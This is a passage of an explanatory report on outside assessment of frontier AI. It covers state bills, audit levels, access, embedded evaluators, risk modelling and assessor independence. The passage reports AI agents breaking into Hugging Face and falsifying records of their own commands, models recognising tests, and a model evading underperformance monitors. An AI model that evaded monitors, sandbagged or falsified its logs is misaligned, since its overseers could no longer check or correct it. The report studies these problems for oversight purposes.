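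The bill would also cover more companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that it lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, which would bring in some capable models that the current laws miss because they were trained with less compute. The bill's strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, including well-funded start-ups that a revenue threshold misses because they have no sales.

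Bauer-Kahan's office justifies the bill partly by citing break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026. The office says it is unclear whether any of them, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, had to be reported to the government under SB 53. Under the law's definitions, an incident usually counts only if somebody dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk materializes, so a break-in that only exposes data may not qualify. Much of what the public knows about these break-ins therefore comes from the companies' voluntary reports. An evaluator working inside a company would depend less on such reports, if the company gave the evaluator access to the right records.

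A companion bill, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would require developers to report every month how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. An independent party would have to verify the figures. The audit would be fairly easy, because an auditor can count chips and hours without deciding how dangerous a model is. But the consequences could be larger than any in the Illinois Act, since the state could limit the computing power used for frontier research and delay the internal use of models that automate that research.

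Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, on the expectation that legislators will fix its technical problems, and writes that it brings SB 53 closer to "what it should have been in the first place". He also endorses SB 27, but calls it much more aggressive and expects some very good objections to its main provisions. Both bills were days old when he wrote. SB 53 lost its audit clause within two months of gaining it, so the provision for embedded evaluators may be dropped too. Newsweek writes that the Great American AI Act, if enacted as drafted, could conflict with California's plans for testing.

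### Where the developers stand

OpenAI has gone furthest in publicly supporting mandatory requirements. In September 2026, it supported two California laws on who may audit AI companies, SB 813 and AB 1405, and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. Neither California law requires developers to commission an audit, so OpenAI has not quite called for mandatory audits. A federal requirement based on capabilities could still be broader than the Illinois Act, since it could cover a dangerous model trained with little compute.

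The Business Software Alliance opposed both laws. According to Xinhua, it objected to California having its own regime for audits and standards while national and international standards were still developing. The concern about duplication is reasonable, because a developer should not need a different audit for each state. But that is a reason for states to accept each other's audits, or for a federal rule, whereas the alliance has preferred that companies assess themselves.

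Anthropic's position on audits is less clear. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists it as a supporter of SB 53 but the July analysis does not, which suggests that it supported the bill only after the audit clause was removed. Its support is therefore not evidence that it wanted audits, but many other provisions changed in the same period, so the timing does not prove that it objected to them either.

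Microsoft favours a larger role for the state. In December 2026, the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that governments would need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, and that industry standards were not enough on their own. A company white paper recommended government evaluation of advanced models and legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. Together, these proposals support having official assessors and some kind of standard that models must meet, which is more than Illinois requires.

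Some employees of the leading developers also welcomed the new California bills. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both, based on what he has heard, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and hoped Google would support them. Both were speaking for themselves. The companies' positions on embedded evaluators will be a better test of their support for outside assessment, because a state-appointed evaluator is much harder for a company to manage than an auditor it hires.

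## What an assessment examines

An outside assessor can examine a model, its safeguards, the security of the computers that hold it, and how its developer makes decisions. Each requires different skills, and a company can do well on one while failing badly on another.

### The model and its safeguards

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. If the model fails, the assessor knows only that these testers could not get it to succeed with the tools and time they had. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than its later users will have. The test may also measure the wrong thing. For example, the Frontier Model Forum notes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that cybersecurity contests may reward skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks.

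Assessors also test what a model is inclined to do, such as deceive its user or treat two groups of people differently. A clean result on these tendencies is weaker evidence than a clean result on capabilities, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that experts at their workshop gave models' ability to recognise tests as one reason to doubt evaluations.

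Safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. If attackers hired for a test fail to get past the safeguards, that shows only that the safeguards withstood those attackers during the test. Real attackers are more numerous and have more time. One public competition, which Ziosi and colleagues cite, collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. The Forum adds that refusal training often changes a model only superficially, so the harmful capability can still be accessed. Safeguards therefore matter most for models that have shown a dangerous capability in testing.

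### The weights and the developer

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the filters or monitoring, so a theft can make a good safeguard result irrelevant. Brundage and colleagues count at least two leading AI companies that have had research secrets stolen, and think there are probably many more. A security assessor tries to break in, reviews code and checks who can access the weights. If the assessor finds no weaknesses, attackers of similar skill would probably struggle too, but a hostile state might not. Assessors also have no agreed method for this work. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), regulators and companies still lack practical ways to verify compliance with AI security standards, and existing audit procedures do not fit some attacks, such as distillation, which requires no break-in.

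An outsider assessing governance reads decision records and interviews staff to find out who can stop a release and whether anyone ever has. The Illinois audit is mostly a governance assessment. A good finding suggests that the company would act on alarming test results, but the tests themselves may still be poor.

Governance also covers the models that a company uses internally, often with wider permissions than any customer gets. Most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface, which reveals little about how the company supervises its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to examine internal agents from within the company. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.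 That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face.

The Anthropic visit is good evidence that outside tests miss things. But it covered only some of the monitoring, so even a perfect result would have left most of the company's internal use unexamined. Charnock and colleagues want future visits to cover at least the monitoring of agents, the restrictions on what they may do, and whether the models behave as intended throughout development and use.

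### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should assess the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor might approve the public chatbot without knowing about a riskier internal model, or the company might loosen a filter after the audit. A model that refuses to help with an attack in a single chat might still carry it out when software splits the work into many small steps.

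They would have auditors cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on AI. They deliberately leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI. To check the list, they compared it with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. Every incident fitted except those that did not involve frontier AI or did no very significant harm. This is mildly reassuring, but a database of past incidents cannot show whether the list covers harms that have not happened yet.

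They then grade audits by how much confidence the conclusion deserves:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
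| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The level describes how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, not how safe the company is, so a level 3 auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible with the methods of the time. The visits to Anthropic and OpenAI were unusually deep but too short for level 2.

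### What the Forum leaves to the developer

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by what they do for the developer. In the safety frameworks it describes, the developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and tests them. Outside assessors can contribute at either stage.

In confirmation, an outside assessor checks the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun a test, review whether the test measures what it should, or check whether the results support the decision to release the model. A rerun can reveal problems that a paper review cannot, such as a scoring error or a result that depends on the wording of one prompt. A paper review also shows only how the company designed the safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work under attack.

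For robustness, outsiders choose their own methods, including adversarial attacks. They are more likely to find a danger the developer never considered, though the Forum warns that their methods vary in quality. The Forum also allows sufficiently independent employees of the developer to do some of this work, which reduces the benefit. The remaining function, supplementation, gives the developer extra expertise or staff for its own tests.

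In a confirmation assessment, the developer chooses the scenario, the test and the limit. In a robustness assessment, the developer doesn't choose the test but still sets the limit. Under all three functions, the developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how much they see. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, but the developer's own tests measure that distance.

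Brundage and colleagues would give the developer much less control over the assessment. Their auditors could set their own criteria and widen the scope when something looked wrong, and from level 3 they could examine any system or decision. But they would still judge the company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Where neither the law nor industry practice limits a risk, the auditors might have only the developer's own limit to apply.

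### A ransomware assessment from start to finish

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to turn test scores into an estimate of harm. The assessor picks a specific scenario, estimates the harm it would cause without AI, and then estimates how much the model would add. The simplified example below uses an invented model, Rowan, and invented figures.

In the scenario, moderately skilled gangs break into small companies' networks, encrypt the files and demand payment. Without AI, 200 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $250,000:

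200 × 50 × 0.04 × $250,000 = $100 million a year

Before any testing, the developer writes down its limit. Rowan may add no more than $20 million a year to this damage.

For the capability test, the developer switches off the safeguards, and Rowan solves 31 of 50 security tasks. The tasks are not attacks on real companies, so the developer asks six security experts what a gang could do with such a model. Their middle estimate is that each gang would make 60 attempts. It would have a 30% chance of getting into a network, then a 60% chance of spreading through it, then a 50% chance of encrypting the files. Multiplied together, these give a success rate of 9%:

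200 × 60 × 0.09 × $250,000 = $270 million a year

Without safeguards, Rowan would add $170 million in damage, far above the limit. The developer trains it to refuse requests for help with attacks and starts monitoring accounts. It then gives 20 hired attackers a week each to get Rowan's help with a complete attack, and two of them succeed. The developer assumes that one gang in ten would also succeed, which reduces the added damage to $17 million.

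This estimate is very uncertain. With two successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%, and that range alone puts the added damage between about $2 million and $54 million. The experts' estimates of the success rate with Rowan's help also varied, from 6% to 14%, which puts the added damage between $8 million and $32 million if one gang in ten gets through.

The developer concludes that the risk is acceptable with the current safeguards because its central estimate of the added damage is $17 million, below its limit of $20 million. An outsider with the same data could conclude that the evidence does not show the added damage is below the limit. They disagree about whether the limit applies to the middle of the estimated range or to the top. The EU's code calls for a safety margin to cover this kind of uncertainty, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies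 often leave one out.

An outsider might also reject some of the assumptions. Changing any one of these would take Rowan over the limit:

| Developer's assumption | Outsider's alternative | Added damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gangs carry out such attacks | Rowan's help would bring in up to 60 less skilled gangs | $25 million |
| Each gang must find its own way past the safeguards | For one month a year, every gang has a method that somebody published | $30 million |
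| 9% of attempts with Rowan's help succeed | 14% succeed, as the most pessimistic expert believes | $32 million |

The choice of comparison can favour the developer. If the gangs already use an equally good model from a competitor, Rowan adds almost nothing. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use many different baselines, including competitors' models, and that total risk can rise gradually and unnoticed as a result. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model adds $17 million in yearly damage compared with the one before. Every model would meet a limit of $20 million, but yearly damage would rise by $170 million in total.

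### What risk models cannot yet measure

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled how much AI increases the risk from nine types of cyberattack. Nine security experts made the estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. The researchers also had a language model play the part of experts. It nearly matched the humans on the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two sets of estimates for the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

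Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to enforce a limit like Rowan's. Consulting more experts would only partly solve this. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that matter most have never happened. Jackson and colleagues call this a fundamental difficulty, since waiting for the evidence would defeat the purpose of the models.

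They also warn that most risk models treat their parameters as independent. Suppose an attack has three steps, and experts are unsure how good an AI model is. It is equally likely to be strong, giving attackers a 70% chance of success at each step, or weak, giving them 30%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But a strong model is strong at every step, so the correct figure is the average of 0.7³ and 0.3³, or 18.5%. Treating the steps as independent would understate the risk by about a third. Modelling the connections is hard, because ten parameters form 45 pairs that might be related.

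Other gaps tend to make the total too low. No team can model every scenario, so workshop participants thought many current estimates might be lower bounds. A lower bound can show that an AI model is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough. Most risk models also describe a single moment, while attackers and defenders keep adapting. As criminals come to use AI routinely, nobody will be able to observe how much damage they would do without it.

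Jackson and colleagues suggest building several different models of the same risk. The models may give different totals but all rank the same safeguard as the most useful, and a company can act on that ranking. Risk models are therefore already useful for deciding what to fix. They are much less reliable for certifying that a risk falls below a limit, so an assessor who certifies this should at least state which assumptions would reverse the conclusion.

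### Catastrophes only, or wider harm too?

The American state laws address catastrophic risk, while the European Parliament's 2023 text also covered wider harms, such as those to basic rights and democracy. Brundage and colleagues find that the laws of California and New York leave out harms such as emotional dependence entirely, while the EU's code covers them in part.

There are good reasons to keep an assessment narrow. Qualified assessors are scarce, and catastrophes are irreversible, whereas courts and regulators already handle discrimination case by case. Ziosi and colleagues add that discrimination and human rights violations are hard to express as risk estimates and poorly suited to capability thresholds.

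Catastrophic risk and discrimination are both hard to measure, so difficulty of measurement is a weak reason to examine only the first. Discrimination is easier to test in one respect. An assessor can give a model 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, with each name suggesting a different group. If the model recommends 620 applicants from one group and 540 from the other, it has a measurable bias. The assessor cannot tell from the model how many people will miss out on a job, since that depends on which employers use it and whether they follow its advice.

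Supporters of a broad assessment can also point to harm that is already happening. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which had given him harmful advice. The conversations were spread over many chats, so a test of single replies could easily have missed the danger. The state laws' threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries would exclude his death.

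A broad assessment raises the problem of how to combine its results. Ziosi and colleagues find no settled method for adding up economic damage, physical danger and violations of rights, or for deciding whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. An assessor can report the results separately. Combining them into one score would be a mistake, because a low risk of cyberattacks does not compensate a job applicant for discrimination. A test like the one with the job applications costs little compared with a study of biological weapons, so there is a strong case for including it, and for leaving assessments of the products that employers actually use to measure the size of the harm.

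### Uses and changes

Nearly every risk is hard to assess by testing the model alone. In *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that nobody can test a foundation model's safety "in a vacuum", because it depends on the users, the interface and the tools that the model can reach. The institute distinguished narrow evaluations, which test the model and its outputs, from broad ones, which study its effects on people, such as whether they rely on it too much. An assessor who sees a model before release can mostly do only narrow evaluations. The best available substitute for broad ones is to test the model in a few likely products and name them in the report, so that a hospital, for example, can see whether the assessor tested the model in a setting like its own.

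A product change can invalidate a finding even if the model stays the same. Suppose Rowan's developer adds a feature that lets Rowan work unattended for days, so gangs using it can make 120 attempts a year instead of 60. The added damage rises from $17 million to $44 million, more than twice the limit, although Rowan's weights and refusals have not changed. Customers can also invalidate a finding by fine-tuning a model, which the Ada Lovelace Institute found may override its safety features.

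Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes materially. Auditors would review slow-moving matters like governance once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a further review, and automated monitoring would watch for changes in day-to-day behaviour. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside the company continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

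There is not yet an agreed threshold for how large a change must be to count as material. Developers adjust their products too often for a full assessment each time, so it makes sense to repeat only the parts that a change affects. For example, assessors would retest the safeguards after a developer adds a filter, and re-estimate the damage after it adds a tool. Some important changes happen outside the company. If somebody published a reliable way around Rowan's refusals, the assumption that one gang in ten gets through would be wrong from that day.

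## What access an assessor needs

An assessor's access limits what they can conclude, however skilled they are. An outsider with an ordinary customer's account could have tried to get past the refusals of Rowan, the invented model in the ransomware example. But they could not have found that Rowan solves 31 of 50 security tasks, because that took a version with the safeguards switched off, and they would not have known what limit the developer wrote down beforehand.

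### Kinds of access

| Access | A question the assessor can answer with it | Why they cannot answer it with less |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the released product | Do the safeguards that customers face stop a known jailbreak? | Documents describe how safeguards should work |
| Querying a version without safeguards | Is the model unable to plan a break-in, or does it only refuse? | The assessor sees the same refusal either way |
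| Fine-tuning | Could a customer or a thief bring back a harmful ability with a little training? | The ability may stay dormant however the assessor words a request |
| Reading the model's reasoning | Did the model fail a task or hold back on purpose? | The final answers look alike |
| Inspecting its internals | Does the model register a user's politics even when its answers seem neutral? | No finite set of answers can rule it out |
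| Documents, logs and staff | Did the company leave its worst test results out of its report? | Nothing in the model records this |

Having one kind of access does not always give an assessor the others. An assessor might have Rowan's complete weights but not know whether the company lets the model run unattended. An auditor in Illinois may have plenty of documents but no model to test.

A model's internals are the numbers it computes while producing an answer, including the probability it gives to each possible next token. Suppose a model almost always refuses a certain dangerous request, but once in 10,000 tries starts its reply with "Yes, here is how". An assessor who can only send queries needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. An assessor who can read the probabilities can calculate the chance of that reply from a single try, by multiplying the probabilities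 of each token in the phrase. This method only covers wording the assessor thought of, so the true chance that the model agrees in some form is higher.

### The argument that queries are too little

When developers first let outsiders test their leading models, they mostly gave them black-box access, which lets testers send queries and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs, so queries can prove that a model has a fault but not that it has none. Assessors have to guess which inputs matter, and their guesses do not reliably find jailbreaks or backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

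With only query access, an assessor also has to test the model and its filters together. If a harmful request fails, the assessor may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. This matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

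An assessor with full (white-box) access can calculate which change to a prompt would push the model furthest towards a harmful answer, and can also fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. They add their own category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code and data. Assessors who know what the company has already tested can test other things, and the company's fine-tuning code can save them weeks of setup.

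Casper and colleagues' case for inspecting internals is less convincing. Their example is a model that panders to its users' political views. An assessor limited to queries could only collect neutral answers. An assessor with access to the internals could train a simple program to predict each user's politics from the model's internal state, and if the program failed, the model would probably not be adjusting its answers. But the program might also fail because it was poorly made, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

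*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the required minimum. Queries give direct evidence about the system, work whatever its design, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with the view that assessors need deeper access, since the minimum may not be enough for every assessment. Querying a model with a thousand pairs of job applications may be enough to find out whether it favours some names, but a thousand queries would not be enough to conclude that no attacker can get it to help with a weapon.

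Developers have since given assessors more access, though unevenly. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. Each developer participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provided its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a risk report, as well as a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

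In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues distinguished between access to the model, information about it and time to assess it, and proposed three levels. The lowest allows queries and provides minimal information, which might suit a minor update. The middle level adds fine-tuning, access to some of the model's internals and substantial information, for models much more capable than their predecessors. The highest provides full access to the internals and comprehensive information, for cases such as a release that depends on the assessment's result. They believe the levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code.

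In this scheme, "black-box" covers both a customer's access and access to a model with visible reasoning and no safeguards. Assessors can answer very different questions with each, so Casper and colleagues were right to ask auditors to disclose exactly what access they had.

### When a model recognises a test

Tests often differ from ordinary work. The task may be unusually tidy, or the opportunity to cheat too obvious. A model may respond to such signs by behaving better than usual without any plan to deceive, because training may have rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

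Suppose a model switches off a security check in 4% of ordinary tasks where doing so would help it finish, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. In 500 test tasks, an assessor should expect to see this twice, which suggests a rate of 0.4%, a tenth of the real one. Running 5,000 tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.4%.

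There is evidence for this concern. Charnock and colleagues report that during one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, raised the same concern about the low deception rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Capability tests are also vulnerable. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted to underperform, could evade monitors designed to detect underperformance.

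An assessor who can read a model's reasoning can set aside the runs in which the model mentions a test, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Access to the reasoning also helps catch misbehaviour in general. In METR's work on monitoring agents, it raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three limits of testing only the finished model: the model may recognize the test, severe risks may arise during internal use long before release, and many severe risks depend on the company's procedures. Logs of real work help with all three. They record what the model did when nobody had set up a test, so it was less likely to change its behavior because it recognized one.

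Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether a model tries to subvert its developer's control:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

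An assessor who has only the finished model can check the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth. Checking the first requires training records, and checking the third requires logs. Versions saved during training are also useful, because a bad tendency may appear halfway through training and no longer be visible by the end.

Logs can be incomplete or falsified. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their own commands. An assessor therefore needs other sources to check the logs against, such as the systems that produced them or the engineers who run those systems.

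### How many days

A short deadline limits an assessor as much as a missing document does. Suppose it takes four working days to fine-tune Rowan and test the result. An assessor with one week has time for only one attempt, while an assessor with 20 working days has time for five. If the assessor with one attempt chooses a poor setting, Rowan scores badly, and the low score looks like evidence that it is safe.

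Under the EU's code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less in 2025. One METR employee's three-week visit to Anthropic in March 2026 was also short by that standard.

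The visit to OpenAI that summer was shorter still. The investigators planned two days on site and stayed for six. They had to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used. Spending five seconds on each entry would take nearly 1,700 hours, while three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run.

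A developer can also restrict the period under investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the request covered only 7 to 13 July. Both scopes exclude OpenAI's response in the days after 13 July, and the public had to rely on the company's own report for it.

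Giving assessors more time may delay the developer's release, and the model may change so much in four weeks that they end up testing an outdated version. Starting earlier would ease both problems, since assessors can test saved versions of the model while training continues.

### Working inside the company

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors work in the developer's offices. The assessors would have the same level of access as employees who do similar risk assessments or, where the work requires it, as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intend.

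The assessors would check company documents, their own tests and interviews with staff against each other. Suppose a document states that monitoring covers 99% of internal agents. An assessor could send test traffic through the monitoring system to see what it catches, then ask the engineers which agents make up the other 1%. If those agents can reach the model's weights, the 99% figure is much less reassuring. An assessor working remotely would probably have to take that figure on trust.

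The most important part of the proposal is the default that developers would grant any request for further information unless they had a specific reason to refuse, which they would tell the assessor. Under most contracts, the assessor has to justify asking for more. Access would still be limited. An assessor of agent monitoring, for example, would get the same information as the monitoring team, but nothing about unreleased products.

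**Security terms.** Assessors would use company laptops, pass personnel checks and work under activity logging. The company could restrict what they take off the premises and revoke their access quickly. These terms are meant to give assessors broad access while limiting what information leaves the company. Some measures, such as escorts, can backfire because an engineer may say less to an assessor who has one.

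**Notes and records.** The agreement would settle in advance who stores the assessors' notes, who may review them and when to delete them. Charnock and colleagues mention review by lawyers and escrow, in which a third party holds the notes. They warn that too much control by the developer would damage the assessment's independence. For example, an assessor might record that a manager overruled a safety warning, and the company might remove the line as commercially sensitive. If the company held the only copy, the evidence would be lost, whereas an original held by a neutral party would at least let the assessor contest the removal.

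When an assessment is published, developers would be allowed to redact sensitive information but not findings that are only unfavourable, and assessors would state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. The terms at OpenAI were looser and let the company redact any non-public information other than an agreed description of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. That is reassuring, but the terms did not guarantee it.

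Different people would carry out successive reviews so that nobody grows too close to the company, and assessors would wait before taking a job with the developer or a competitor. Each new assessor has to learn the company's systems, which is a serious drawback when few people can do the work. If no replacement is available, colleagues who work elsewhere could review the findings instead.

Serious findings would go to a named senior employee responsible for safety and, if that person did not resolve them, to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues also want a way to escalate exceptional cases to government, but expect this to be hard to set up while the visits are voluntary. The developer would promise not to sue assessors for testing within the agreed scope.

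In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

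"Employee-like access" can mean different levels of access, since an intern and a chief scientist are both employees. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks companies to be open about the nature of the access and the terms of the work. Without those details, readers cannot tell one company's "employee-like access" from another's. The letter also asks each company to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

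### The developer's case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and to show first that they can protect it. Developers have four main concerns, and researchers have proposed ways to address each.

| Concern | Arrangement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The assessor's tests run on the developer's servers, or the assessor works in a secure room on site | Some test outputs could help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model |
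| Trade secrets | Confidentiality agreements, waiting periods before joining a competitor, and showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team | People remember what they have seen |
| Dangerous information | Only assessors with strong security get models without safeguards, and they leave attack methods out of public reports | The public cannot check some of the evidence |
| Staff time | A single contact person and standard contracts | Engineers and lawyers still have to do much of the work |

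Theft of the model weights is the most serious concern because a developer cannot undo it. This is a good reason to control where assessors work, but not to keep them out. Remote access means sending credentials over the internet, and the assessor's network might be easier to break into than the developer's. Working on site avoids much of this risk and lets the assessor see more.

The risk of leaking trade secrets is a weaker objection to giving assessors access. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, so employees may carry more know-how to competitors than auditors would. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, though the assessor would then have to trust the summary.

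A model without safeguards could help a malicious assessor carry out a cyberattack, and a list of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals. But when the risk of misuse keeps evidence from the public, somebody independent has to see that evidence. Anthropic cites this risk as one reason it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, and for that reason lets outside evaluators see more than the public.

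Developers may also fear embarrassment or lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues note that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an assessor's records. They argue that developers largely have to accept this risk, since the point of an assessment is to find such problems. They also mention an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before publication. This might attract nervous companies, but it would also let them keep the worst reports from being published.

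### What remains unsettled

Assessors still have no reliable way to know whether a company has left something out, such as a model or a set of logs. Only the highest levels of assurance would rule that out, and nobody can yet provide them. Researchers are working on tools that would let outsiders check data without seeing it, such as sealed computing hardware and proofs that confirm a statement without revealing the data behind it. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before developers can rely on them at scale. As of September 2026, they also knew of no trial of on-site assessment for the controls that confine a company's internal AI agents, perhaps because the details would be useful to an attacker.

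Good access does not guarantee a useful result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if assessors have too few resources or if companies give their findings little weight.

It is also unclear who should settle disputes about access. Casper and colleagues suggested a process in which developers could object to particular requests and someone would rule on the objections, but under voluntary contracts the developer makes the final decision. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses it access, but an evaluator whom the developer appoints under the EU's code can do little more than record a refusal or withdraw.

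## What makes an assessor independent

An assessor who has seen everything may still have reasons to go easy on the developer. The developer may be its largest client, for instance, or may decide next year whether to let it back in. Nobody can check "independence" as a single quality, but it breaks down into six questions that a reader could settle from contracts, accounts and staff records. These are typical answers for three kinds of assessor:

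| | Consultancy hired by the developer | Non-profit with free access under a confidentiality agreement | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it? | The developer | The developer, by choosing whom to let in | The government, though the developer may have to agree |
| Who pays? | The developer | Mostly donors | Taxpayers |
| Who sets the scope? | The developer | Both, by negotiation | The institute, within the access it gets |
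| Who may stop publication? | The developer | Often the developer | The government, and perhaps the developer |
| What other business do they share? | Perhaps other consulting work | Future access, joint research | Public contracts, hopes of investment |
| Who moves between them? | Security staff | Researchers | Researchers and officials |

The consultancy does badly on almost every question. It may still do honest work, but if it softened a finding, nobody outside the two companies would know.

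A non-profit assessor looks much more independent because the developer pays it nothing, but a developer can gain as much influence by providing free access as by paying a fee. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with developers to see future models, which may discourage them from publishing anything damaging. These organisations are also small. In January 2026, Apollo Research had roughly 15 to 20 staff and METR had between 21 and 50. If a team of 20 studies unreleased models from four companies and one company withdraws access, the team loses a quarter of its subject matter, which donors cannot replace.

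A government institute has the most secure income. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But it tests models by agreement, so it too needs the developers' goodwill, and its government may buy from them or want them to build data centres. The European Commission depends less on goodwill because it can demand access.

Independence in one respect does not make up for a lack of it in another. For example, a developer that can veto the report still controls what the public learns, even if it cannot choose, pay or direct its assessor.

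### "External" audits that developers controlled

Raji and co-authors found in 2022 that many early audits described as "external" were hybrids. In Ziosi and colleagues' summary of the finding, the developer selected and paid the assessor, defined the scope and might be able to veto the publication of negative results. Ziosi and colleagues also cite Becerra Sandoval and Jing, who argued in 2025 that such conditions also affect the methods, favouring fast numerical tests over slower studies of a system's effects on people. A developer that wants an answer in three weeks will get benchmark scores rather than a study of whether patients rely too much on a chatbot, so the report could be accurate and still miss the main harm.

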